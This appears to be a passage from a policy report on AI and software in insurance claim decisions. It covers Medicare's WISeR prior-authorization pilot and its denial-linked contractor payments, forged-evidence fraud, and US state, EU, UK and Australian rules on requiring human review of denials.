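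Better evidence comes from studies with comparison groups. In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (2023), Brot-Goldberg, Burn and colleagues studied low-income people whom Medicare had randomly assigned to drug plans. Prior authorization cut use of the restricted drugs by about 27%. It saved $96 per person per year and cost about $10 in paperwork. Around half of the patients who didn't get a restricted drug took a related one, and the rest took nothing. The evidence for the savings is convincing, but it is harder to establish whether the patients who took nothing needed the drug.

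Maggie Shi's *Monitoring for Waste* (2024) studied contractors that audited hospital admissions after Medicare had paid. Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on the audits, mostly because hospitals admitted fewer patients afterwards. Shi found no evidence that patients' health suffered, but hospitals' administrative costs rose. The study is a good argument for paying first and checking later, since the patients in the audited cases had already received their care.

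Neither study compared software with people. According to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026), no public data show whether AI makes insurers' decisions better or worse. There is causal evidence that reviewing claims reduces spending, but almost none on what automating the reviews adds.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026, the government began paying technology companies to review treatment requests in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorization. The pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers six states and is due to run through 2031. It applies to services that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. A provider can skip the request, but the company then reviews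 the bill before Medicare pays it.

The case for the pilot is based partly on earlier programs. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) reports that Medicare spent $51 million on five outpatient services in the last six months of 2019 and $35 million in the same months of 2023, after the agency began requiring approval for them. The pandemic came between those periods, so the drop may have other causes too. An evaluation of prior authorization for repeated ambulance trips found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

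WISeR pays the companies in an unusual way. For each refused request that never leads to a paid claim, CMS takes the average amount it would have paid, subtracts a discount for refusals that its ordinary contractors would have made anyway, and gives the company a percentage of the rest. It then adjusts the payment for the quality of the company's work. The American Hospital Association puts the companies' share at 10% to 20%, according to HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the advocacy site HEALTH CARE un-covered, gives a figure of up to 25%.

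With a 15% share and a 3% discount, a company earns $1,000 × 0.97 × 0.15 = $145.50 for refusing a $1,000 treatment. It earns nothing for approving one. It also earns nothing when a doctor learns the rules and stops requesting useless treatments, though that saves Medicare just as much.

CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes several safeguards. A clinician must review every refusal. Providers can resubmit a request as often as they like at the company's expense, and the company gets at most one payment for refusing it repeatedly. If the provider wins an appeal, the company loses its payment. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a company that makes too many mistakes. It plans to exempt providers whose requests consistently meet the rules.

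The quality adjustment looks too small to deter wrongful refusals. Records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS show that a low score reduces a company's payments by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a company correctly refuses 1,000 of these $1,000 treatments and earns $145,500. If it also wrongly refuses 500 others, and half of those refusals stand, it earns another $36,375. Even after a 10% cut to its total payments, it earns about $18,000 more than if it had made only the correct refusals, before the cost of handling resubmissions. The threat of removal from the program may be a stronger deterrent. CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible," according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

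The clinician's review doesn't remove the incentive to refuse claims, because the clinician is employed by or contracted to a company that profits from refusals.

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the results in October 2026. They compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Steroid injections fell by 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, which is good evidence that the new requirement caused the drop. The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, perhaps because doctors learned how to get approvals or the companies fixed their early problems.

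The study doesn't show how much of the lost care patients needed. EFF reports that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. In Texas, officials estimated that 62% of requests succeeded on the first try, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. CMS chose services with a history of misuse, so a high refusal rate was to be expected and doesn't by itself show that the refusals were wrong.

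The delays are easier to judge. In February, CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes similar warnings to three other companies. It also describes a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval alone took four to eight weeks, whereas patients used to have the whole procedure within about two weeks. The hospitals also hired staff for the paperwork. In their replies, two of the companies largely blamed the rushed start. The Ohio company told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, which protected patients but gave up the savings.

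Nobody has published the pilot's net savings after the companies' fees and providers' costs. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites KFF's finding that skin substitutes made up $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent nationally on the targeted services in 2024. Their average cost per service had risen from $2,300 to $21,200 in five years. Medicare has since changed how it pays for them, and cutting an inflated price can save money without claim review.

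The pilot's future is uncertain. A House committee voted in June to cut off its funding, but in July Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The temporary spending law that kept it running expires on December 11, 2026.

### Fraud and forged evidence

Automatic approval shifts the risk toward wrongful payments, and some people will look for claims the software always pays. Forging evidence has become easy. Allianz UK said in 2024 that cases of people using apps to alter photographs, videos or documents rose by 300% between 2021–22 and 2022–23. It didn't give the number of cases, so the figure doesn't show how common forgery is. Image generators have improved greatly since then.

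An insurer can deter some forged claims with random checks. Suppose a forged claim pays $400, and a person who gets caught loses $2,000 through a canceled policy and legal trouble. If the forgery costs $50 to make, it stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught exceeds 350/2,400, or about 15%. If AI reduces the cost to $1, that threshold rises only to about 17%.

Better fakes also make checks less effective, which is the larger problem. If examiners recognize 90% of forgeries, the insurer has to check about 18% of claims to reach that 17%. If they recognize only 40%, it has to check 42%. At $20 per check, the average checking cost per claim rises from less than $4 to more than $8.

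An examiner who looks at the same fake photograph may be no better than the software at detecting it. New Zealand's weekly checks had the same limitation. The insurer needs evidence from another source, such as a call to the garage or a physical inspection. It can also require claimants to take photographs inside its app, which makes it harder to submit an altered file.

Random checks also do little against people who have nothing to lose, such as a gang that can abandon a stolen identity after one refusal. KFF describes two people who billed Medicare for thousands of orthotic braces, many of which the patients had not requested, and moved the billing from one of their companies to another to avoid payment suspensions. Software that compares bills across companies has an advantage here, because each bill might look ordinary to an examiner who reads one file at a time.

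### When doctors and patients use AI

Providers are buying AI as well. Mello and colleagues describe tools that collect evidence from a patient's record, fill in insurers' forms, pick out the denials most likely to be overturned and draft the appeals. A complete first request saves both sides money. But if every hospital uses software to write the most persuasive request, insurers can no longer learn much about a patient from a well-written letter and will want the original record. Hospitals can also use AI to find every billable item in a chart. Some will be services they used to forget to bill, and others will be exaggerations. Each side may then buy better software mainly because the other has, with little benefit to patients.

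AI could help claimants more with appeals, because few people appeal now. If it raised the share of wrongful denials appealed from 10% to 50%, and people still won 80% of their appeals, an insurer would keep $300 of each $500 it wrongly denied, instead of $460. Handling the extra appeals would cost it another $40. Wrongful denials would still be profitable, but much less so. The success rate might fall as people appealed weaker cases, and an insurer could use AI to reject appeals more cheaply.

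Mello and colleagues also warn about tools that predict which appeals will succeed. These tools learn from the insurer's past decisions on appeals, so if an insurer persistently rejected good ones, the tool would learn to advise patients against appealing.

### Ways to regulate the money

The most direct rule is to ban pay that depends on denials. Federal rules already forbid employer health plans from hiring, paying or promoting reviewers based on how likely they are to support a denial. This addresses individuals' pay, but a company can also influence its staff through targets, as naviHealth reportedly did with its forecasts of patients' stays. It can also hire a contractor for a share of the savings, and a ban should cover those contracts too. Paying a flat fee for each decision would remove the reward for denying claims, but it would encourage haste unless the fee also depended on accuracy.

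If regulators keep paying by results, they could at least reward correcting underpayments as well as wrongful payments. Medicare's recovery auditors earn a percentage of the wrongful payments they recover, which they must return if the provider wins an appeal. They also earn a fee for finding underpayments. WISeR has a version of the appeal safeguard but nothing like the fee for finding underpayments.

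Interest on late payments is too small to deter denials. At New York's rate, it comes to about $35 on a $500 claim paid seven months late. In the earlier example, a wrongful denial is worth $449 to the insurer after $1 for the decision and an average of $10 for appeals. Only 8% of these denials are successfully appealed, so removing the profit would take a penalty of about $5,600 per successful appeal. If half of the claimants appealed, about $620 would be enough. Higher penalties therefore deter more when appeals are easier.

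A penalty for every lost appeal would also discourage insurers from conceding appeals and punish them for denials that were reasonable until new evidence arrived. Basing penalties on random audits avoids both problems. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials averaging $500, and independent physicians examine 400 of them and find that 13% were wrong. The insurer could then owe $6.5 million for an estimated 13,000 wrongful denials, whether or not anyone appealed. The true rate would probably be between 10% and 16%, so a cautious regulator could base the penalty on 10%.

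Insurers will approve more claims automatically if they can recover wrongful payments later. The right to recover needs limits, or a quick approval gives the claimant little security. A reasonable rule would let the insurer reclaim money from people who gave it false information, but make it bear the cost of its own misjudgments. A patient who accurately described a treatment could then rely on the approval.

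Publication would help regulators and customers judge an insurer's whole process. Mello and colleagues want regulators to require insurers to disclose which AI tools they used, how they used them and what the results were. The most useful figures would separate decisions by process, which an overall denial rate does not do. They would show how many claims software approved, how many it recommended denying, how often reviewers disagreed, and how many decisions of each kind an audit found wrong.

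Software and examiners should also have to meet the same error standard, with wrongful denials and wrongful payments weighted by the harm they do. A simple comparison of error rates would be unfair to the examiners, because approve-only automation leaves them the hard claims. An insurer could instead have software and examiners decide the same 600 claims without seeing each other's answers, and ask an independent panel to judge both. That sample is usually large enough to detect a difference between error rates of 2% and 5%. The insurer would issue the examiners' decisions as usual, so the test would put no claimant at extra risk.

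## When does the law require a person to decide?

Penalties and audits make wrongful denials expensive. Lawmakers can also require a person to make the decision, and American states have been doing this quickly in health insurance. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven such laws from this year. Their wording differs enough that a doctor who signs a machine's denial without opening the file would break some of them but may comply with others.

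### What the words demand

The weakest wording only bars AI from being the "sole basis" of a denial. The Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* uses it. Since July 1, 2026, Iowa insurers may use AI for the initial review of a prior authorization request, but when the question is medical necessity, AI can't be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading the request. (Downgrading means treating an urgent request as an ordinary one, or approving a lesser service.)

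Suppose a model recommends refusing a scan and a physician clicks "agree" two seconds later. Under a rule that bars a model's output from being the "sole basis" for a denial, the insurer can argue that this denial had two bases, the output and the physician's agreement. A court might not accept this. The judge in the Cigna case rejected a similar argument about a medical director who merely pushes a button, but that judge was interpreting a health plan's promise that a medical director would make the decision, and a "sole basis" rule contains no such promise.

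The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 1, 2025, is much stricter. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, even in part. A licensed clinician competent in the medical issues must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Because the law lists what the clinician must consider, an investigator can check a decision against that list.

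The Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) passed both chambers with no votes against and took effect on June 11, 2026. It has nearly the same list but bars AI only from being the "sole means" of a denial. It also states that algorithms may process and approve requests, so approve-only automation is plainly legal there. California's law is less clear on this point. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which could be read to include approvals, but another provision reserves only denials and modifications.

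Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after June 30, 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review any denial based on medical necessity before it goes out. The director must exercise "independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

The law does not refer to AI. The Arizona Legislature first considered a House version that expressly barred AI from denying claims, but the final wording applies equally to recommendations from software, a nurse or a contractor. Arguing that a program isn't AI, as Cigna does about PxDx, therefore does not exempt an insurer from the law.

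The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) will impose a similar rule from January 1, 2027, but the requirement of independent judgment won't apply if a reviewer who doesn't know the patient's condition consults a specialist. Even then, the reviewer may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

Georgia's *Senate Bill 444*, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027, forbids AI to issue a denial until a person has conducted a review in which a "clinical peer participates". Software may not supersede that peer's judgment. The final version is stricter than an earlier draft, which used the phrase "sole basis". But "participates" could mean answering one question over the phone, and if the peer never forms a judgment, the ban on superseding it would have little effect.

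Indiana's law concerns downcoding, a kind of partial denial. For example, a doctor bills for a long, complex visit and the insurer pays for a simpler one. Since July 1, 2026, the Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) has barred insurers from using an automated tool as the sole basis for downcoding on medical necessity unless an employee or contractor, who needs no medical training, reviews the patient's medical record.

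Indiana specifies what the reviewer must read but doesn't require any expertise, and Iowa will soon do almost the reverse. For requests made from January 1, 2027, a physician in the same or a similar specialty must make and sign any denial of another physician's request. Iowa's law requires the reviewer to consider medical records on appeal, but it has no such requirement for the first decision.

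### A two-second approval under each law

Suppose software recommends denying a claim as not medically necessary or, in Indiana, reducing the payment. A suitably qualified physician then approves the recommendation in two seconds without opening the record.

| State | In force | What a lawful denial requires | Two-second approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 1, 2025 | Clinician considers the patient's history and circumstances | Unlawful |
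| Washington | June 11, 2026 | Clinician considers the patient's history and circumstances | Unlawful |
| Arizona | After June 30, 2026 | Medical director reviews individually and judges independently | Unlawful |
| Indiana | July 1, 2026 | Any employee or contractor reviews the medical record | Unlawful |
| Iowa, current rule | July 1, 2026 | Some basis besides AI | Possibly lawful |
| Iowa, added rule | January 1, 2027 | Physician in a similar specialty decides and signs | Unclear |
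| Georgia | January 1, 2027 | Person conducts a review in which a clinical peer participates | Unclear |
| Utah | January 1, 2027 | Reviewer judges independently, or consults a specialist | Unlawful |

*A plain reading of each law's words, not a court's ruling.*

If the physician glances at the record for even 30 seconds, most of the "unlawful" entries become arguable, because none of these rules sets a minimum review time. Independence is especially hard to prove, because a physician who studied the file and agreed with the software leaves the same signature as one who didn't look.

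Requiring reviewers to document their reasoning would help ensure that a person makes the decision. Pennsylvania's House Bill 1925 would require clinicians to review the records, document their assessment and exercise judgment independent of the AI, according to a comparison of state bills on Mondaq. Oklahoma's House Bill 3675 would require a human review but wouldn't require independent judgment or stop the reviewer from relying on the AI's output. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) reported in July that Pennsylvania's bill had stalled and Oklahoma's was still pending, while similar bills in New Hampshire and Louisiana had died.

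### What insurers have to disclose

One of California's most useful requirements is simple and predates its AI rules. When an insurer denies a request, its letter to the doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so a medical director who signed 60,000 denials in a month could expect many calls from doctors.

California law also requires insurers to open their software to state inspection, review its performance periodically and describe its use in written policies that anyone can request. The AI provisions don't require insurers to tell consumers when AI contributed to a decision, although Leong and Kumarasamy (2025) say the law does in *Insurers Face New Rules as AI Enters the Claims Process*. A patient who requests the policies could therefore learn that the insurer uses software, but not whether it played any part in a particular denial.

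Indiana requires insurers to disclose when they use AI to deny a prior authorization request or downcode a claim. Utah requires them to disclose only their general use of AI. Nebraska's law, according to another Mondaq article, requires disclosure to the regulator, providers, each patient and the public, and lets the regulator audit automated systems at any time. Alabama's *SB63* relies more on insurers' own assurances, requiring them to certify their AI tools to the regulator every year.

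Insurers in Washington will have to report what percentage of their prior authorization denials AI aided, according to the National Law Review. This percentage does not measure how often reviewers reject the software's recommendations, because it counts only the denials that survived review. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials and AI aided 6,000 of them. The insurer would report 60% whether the software recommended 6,010 denials and reviewers rejected 10, or it recommended 8,000 and they rejected 2,000.

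Utah requires insurers to report how many requests they denied because the provider sent incomplete information. These figures would help show whether insurers facing a deadline deny incomplete requests instead of waiting for the missing records. The reporting requirement expires in July 2029.

Indiana has also made it easier to correct a mistake that software repeats. A provider can appeal similar downcoded claims in batches, so a clinic with 200 identical reductions can contest them together instead of one at a time.

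### Denials that the state laws miss

Most of these laws cover only medical necessity. If software denies a request because the plan excludes the treatment or the patient's coverage has ended, a clinician usually doesn't have to review it. This makes sense when the fact is simple and the database is right, but an insurer may be able to avoid review by choosing how to describe a denial. In the earlier example of back surgery with a missing therapy record, the insurer could call its refusal "incomplete documentation" instead of "not medically necessary" and argue that no clinician had to review it.

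California partly closes this gap. When an insurer there hasn't received information it requested and reasonably needs, it must tell the doctor and patient in writing that it can't decide yet and what is missing. Iowa may go further in 2027, because its requirement for a specialist reviewer isn't expressly limited to medical necessity.

Whether a law applies also depends on the stage of the claim. Washington's and Utah's rules on reviewers cover prior authorization, so they wouldn't apply to a program like PxDx, which checks bills after treatment. California's and Arizona's rules apply both before and after treatment. Indiana's law covers bills and forbids insurers to downcode a claim solely because of the reported diagnosis code. That is close to what PxDx does, except that PxDx leads to full denials. Illinois has also passed a downcoding law, and Becker's reports that it will require a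 person to make or review every downcoding decision from January 2028.

Another gap comes from how the laws define the tools they cover. Iowa's current rule covers an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm or system", and an insurer could argue that a fixed list of codes doesn't qualify. California avoids this argument by adding "other software tool". The difference matters because UMR's alleged bulk denials may not have involved AI.

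### Employer plans, Medicare and Medicaid

Federal law creates the largest gap in state rules on AI. ERISA, the 1974 statute that governs private employers' benefit plans, lets states regulate insurance policies that employers buy but generally not plans that employers fund themselves. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, and KFF concludes that federal law would probably override state rules on AI in their claims.

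Two people in Los Angeles can have cards from the same insurance company but different legal protection. One works for a small firm that bought a policy, so California's rule about who decides protects her. The other works for a large company that funds its own plan and pays the insurer to run it. That worker can't count on the rule, even though the same software and medical director may handle both requests.

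Federal law does give the second worker a "full and fair" review, which is partly defined in the Labor Department's claims rule. If she appeals, the plan must assign someone who didn't make the first decision and won't defer to it, and that person must consult a health professional if the denial involved medical judgment. So the rule clearly requires a person at the appeal, but few patients appeal. KFF notes that there is no federal guidance yet on what "full and fair" means for AI.

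Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage rules have directly required insurers to base medical necessity decisions on the individual patient's circumstances and to have a physician or other professional with suitable expertise review denials. KLRD quotes the rule as allowing insurers to use algorithms on those conditions. Under CMS guidance from 2024, an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing care but can't end coverage on the prediction alone. This guidance addresses the central allegation in the nH Predict lawsuit.

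In late 2024, CMS proposed a further rule that would have required insurers to provide services equitably whether a person or an automated system made the decision. The final rule of April 2025 left out this requirement.

Medicaid's rules are older and don't mention AI. Whenever a managed care plan denies services, they require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make the decision. This presumably means a human, but the rule has the same weakness as Iowa's because it names the decision-maker without describing the review. States can add conditions through their contracts with the plans, and the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid has drafted recommendations on automation.

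### Florida's bill on property and motor claims

None of the seven state laws in the table covers damage to a car or a house. A Florida bill, HB 527, would have applied to most kinds of insurance, including workers' compensation. The House passed it 108–0 on March 5, 2026, but it died in the Senate Rules Committee eight days later, according to the official record, the Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026). A companion bill, SB 202, died in another committee the same day. Some trade publications wrongly describe HB 527 as law.

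The bill combined two of the wordings above. AI could not be the sole basis for denying or reducing a claim, and a qualified person had to make the decision. Under an earlier version, that person would have had to analyze the claim independently of any software, check the software's output, and determine that the policy didn't cover the claim, according to a staff analysis, the Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026). The person had to have legal authority to adjust claims, a more suitable qualification for vehicle damage claims than a medical license.

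That version also required insurers to record who made each denial and the date and time of the decision. An examiner who denied 50 claims in ten seconds would leave 50 nearly identical times in the file.

Associated Industries of Florida, a business lobby, opposed the bill in AIF's *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026*. Insurers argued that they are legally responsible for their decisions whether or not they use AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI*. That is true, but that responsibility protects claimants only if they discover the mistake and contest it. House staff couldn't estimate what the bill would cost.

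For motor and home insurance, the closest thing to a national standard is the NAIC's model bulletin on AI, adopted in December 2023. KFF counted at least 25 states that had issued guidance based on it by April 2026. The bulletin covers all state-regulated insurance at every stage, including claims. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep written policies on AI, test their systems and answer regulators' questions about them. Leong and Kumarasamy note that insurers remain responsible for software bought from outside companies.

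The bulletin doesn't require a person to decide anything. It treats the degree of human involvement in the final decision as one factor in how strict an insurer's controls should be. An insurer in one of those states could let software deny windshield claims without review if it followed the ordinary rules on fair claims handling and could show regulators how it controlled the system. Colorado has gone further on discrimination with a 2021 law that forbids insurers to use outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that discriminate unfairly, but that law doesn't require a human reviewer either.

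### European law and the SCHUFA judgment

In Europe, data protection law applies to all kinds of insurance. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a large claim would normally have such an effect.

A company may still automate the decision if automation is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. An insurer may use health data in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A motor insurer can therefore more easily justify automating a claim for a broken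 headlight than one for a broken leg.

European regulators have read "solely" more strictly than Iowa's similar phrase, "sole basis". Their guidelines require human oversight to be meaningful rather than a token gesture, and to be carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a debt. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA for information about it. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid the rules because it didn't make the decision, and the lender might be unable to explain a score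 it hadn't calculated.

The same reasoning could apply when an outside company scores insurance claims. If examiners nearly always follow a vendor's fraud score, the score may count as the decision even though an examiner signs every letter. The court didn't define how strongly someone must draw on a score. The case also involved two separate companies, which leaves some doubt about whether the judgment covers an insurer that builds its own model. Still, the judgment focuses on what reviewers do with a recommendation, which is a better test than whether a person's name appears on the denial.

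In a 2025 case about the credit scorer Dun & Bradstreet, the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. A company can't meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula.

Germany has sensibly adapted these rules to insurance. Its Federal Data Protection Act lets software decide a claim under an insurance contract if the decision grants the request in full. This provision writes approve-only automation into law and spares insurers from obtaining consent for decisions that no claimant would want to contest. The Act also permits automated decisions that apply binding fee schedules for medical treatment, but if the insurer pays less than the patient asked for, the patient can demand human intervention.

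In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. Under its proposal, a company could rely on contractual necessity to automate a decision even if a person could have made the same decision. This would give insurers a firmer basis for automating claims, but they would still have to follow the stricter rules on health data.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when companies use it to assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not when private insurers use it to decide claims. The Act also lists AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits and services, including health care, so it covers some public insurance decisions. The duties for high-risk AI, once they apply, include oversight by people who understand automation bias, a term the Act uses.

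### Britain and Australia make more room for software

The UK inherited the GDPR's general restriction on solely automated decisions, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows such decisions, subject to safeguards. A company must tell people about a significant automated decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and have a person intervene if they ask. The old restriction largely remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as medical records.

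Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behavior. A two-second signature should not count as meaningful involvement. If a British motor insurer's examiners sign without reading, the decision is automated but still lawful if the insurer provides the safeguards, whereas a Californian health insurer that does the same has broken the law on who may decide.

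Australia's social security law allows the head of the department to arrange for a computer program to make decisions, and the law treats each decision as that official's own. This makes clear who is legally responsible but does not give claimants a human review before the decision. A 2026 bill on the country's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with permanent disabilities, is a further move toward automation.

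Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against welfare recipients by spreading their annual income evenly over two-week periods, much as Michigan did with quarterly wages. Requiring a person to apply the same averaging rule wouldn't have helped.

### Should the law require human review?

Supporters often argue first that a person should be responsible for the decision. Tina Orwall, the state senator who sponsored Washington's law, argued in the Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026) that only physicians should have the power to deny care, because they have taken an oath to do no harm. The law, however, also lets other licensed health professionals deny requests. And the oath gives patients little protection if the physician never learns anything about them.

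A better argument is that claimants bear most of the harm from wrongful denials, so without regulation insurers tend to spend too little on checking for them. A legal minimum level of checking corrects for this even when nobody appeals.

The cost seems manageable if the rule covers only denials. If a physician is paid $150 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each file, a review costs $37.50. Reviewing all 4.1 million of Medicare Advantage's prior authorization denials in 2024 would cost about $154 million and take about 500 physicians working full-time for a year. That is about $2.90 for each of the program's nearly 53 million decisions.

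A rule that requires human review of approvals as well as denials is much harder to justify. If insurers deny 77 of every 1,000 requests, reviewing the denials for 15 minutes each takes about 19 hours, while reviewing all the requests takes 250 hours. Patients with straightforward requests would wait for a review that almost never changed the answer. Mondaq describes Pennsylvania's bill as requiring a clinician to review the records before any determination, so the bill appears to have this flaw.

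The objection that human review causes delay is weaker when people review only denials. A patient whom the software would have refused loses little by waiting a day for a reviewer who might approve the claim, unless the patient needs the final refusal to appeal or look for another treatment.

The most serious objection to requiring a person to decide is that insurers can comply in name only. A 15-minute review costs $37.50, while a 1.2-second signature costs about five cents and produces the same letter. If the law requires only a signature, insurers have a strong financial incentive to skip the review, and patients may then trust a denial more because a doctor's name is on it. California's list of what the clinician must consider, together with Florida's proposed time records, would make token reviews harder to hide.

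Mandatory review could also outlast its usefulness if software became more accurate than reviewers on some kinds of claim, because a permanent rule would still require insurers to involve the less accurate reviewers. None of the seven laws in the table exempts insurers whose software proves accurate in an independent test. But such a test would have to cover wrongful denials on hard cases, and the evidence so far falls far short of that.

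### Could federal law override the states?

In 2025, congressional Republicans failed to pass a 10-year ban on state regulation of AI. That July, the Trump administration recommended withholding AI-related federal funding from states with burdensome AI rules, and in December it set up a Justice Department task force by executive order to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy. It has since asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while preserving states' general powers to prevent fraud and protect consumers.

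As of May 2026, this last proposal was a set of recommendations with few details and nothing specific to insurance claims, according to KFF. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. Insurers have to follow the state laws in force until Congress overrides them or a court strikes one down.

State insurance regulation also has unusual protection under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which prevents a federal law from displacing it unless that law specifically relates to insurance. If Congress passed a broad AI law that didn't mention insurance, states could argue that their rules on denials still applied. Congress could override those rules by clearly stating that it meant to.

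A state law's wording could then affect how vulnerable it is to a federal law against state AI regulation, though its drafters may not have planned this. Iowa's current rule restricts AI by name, so it is an obvious target. Arizona's rule governs how medical directors review a denial and doesn't mention AI, so it would be much harder to attack on that ground.
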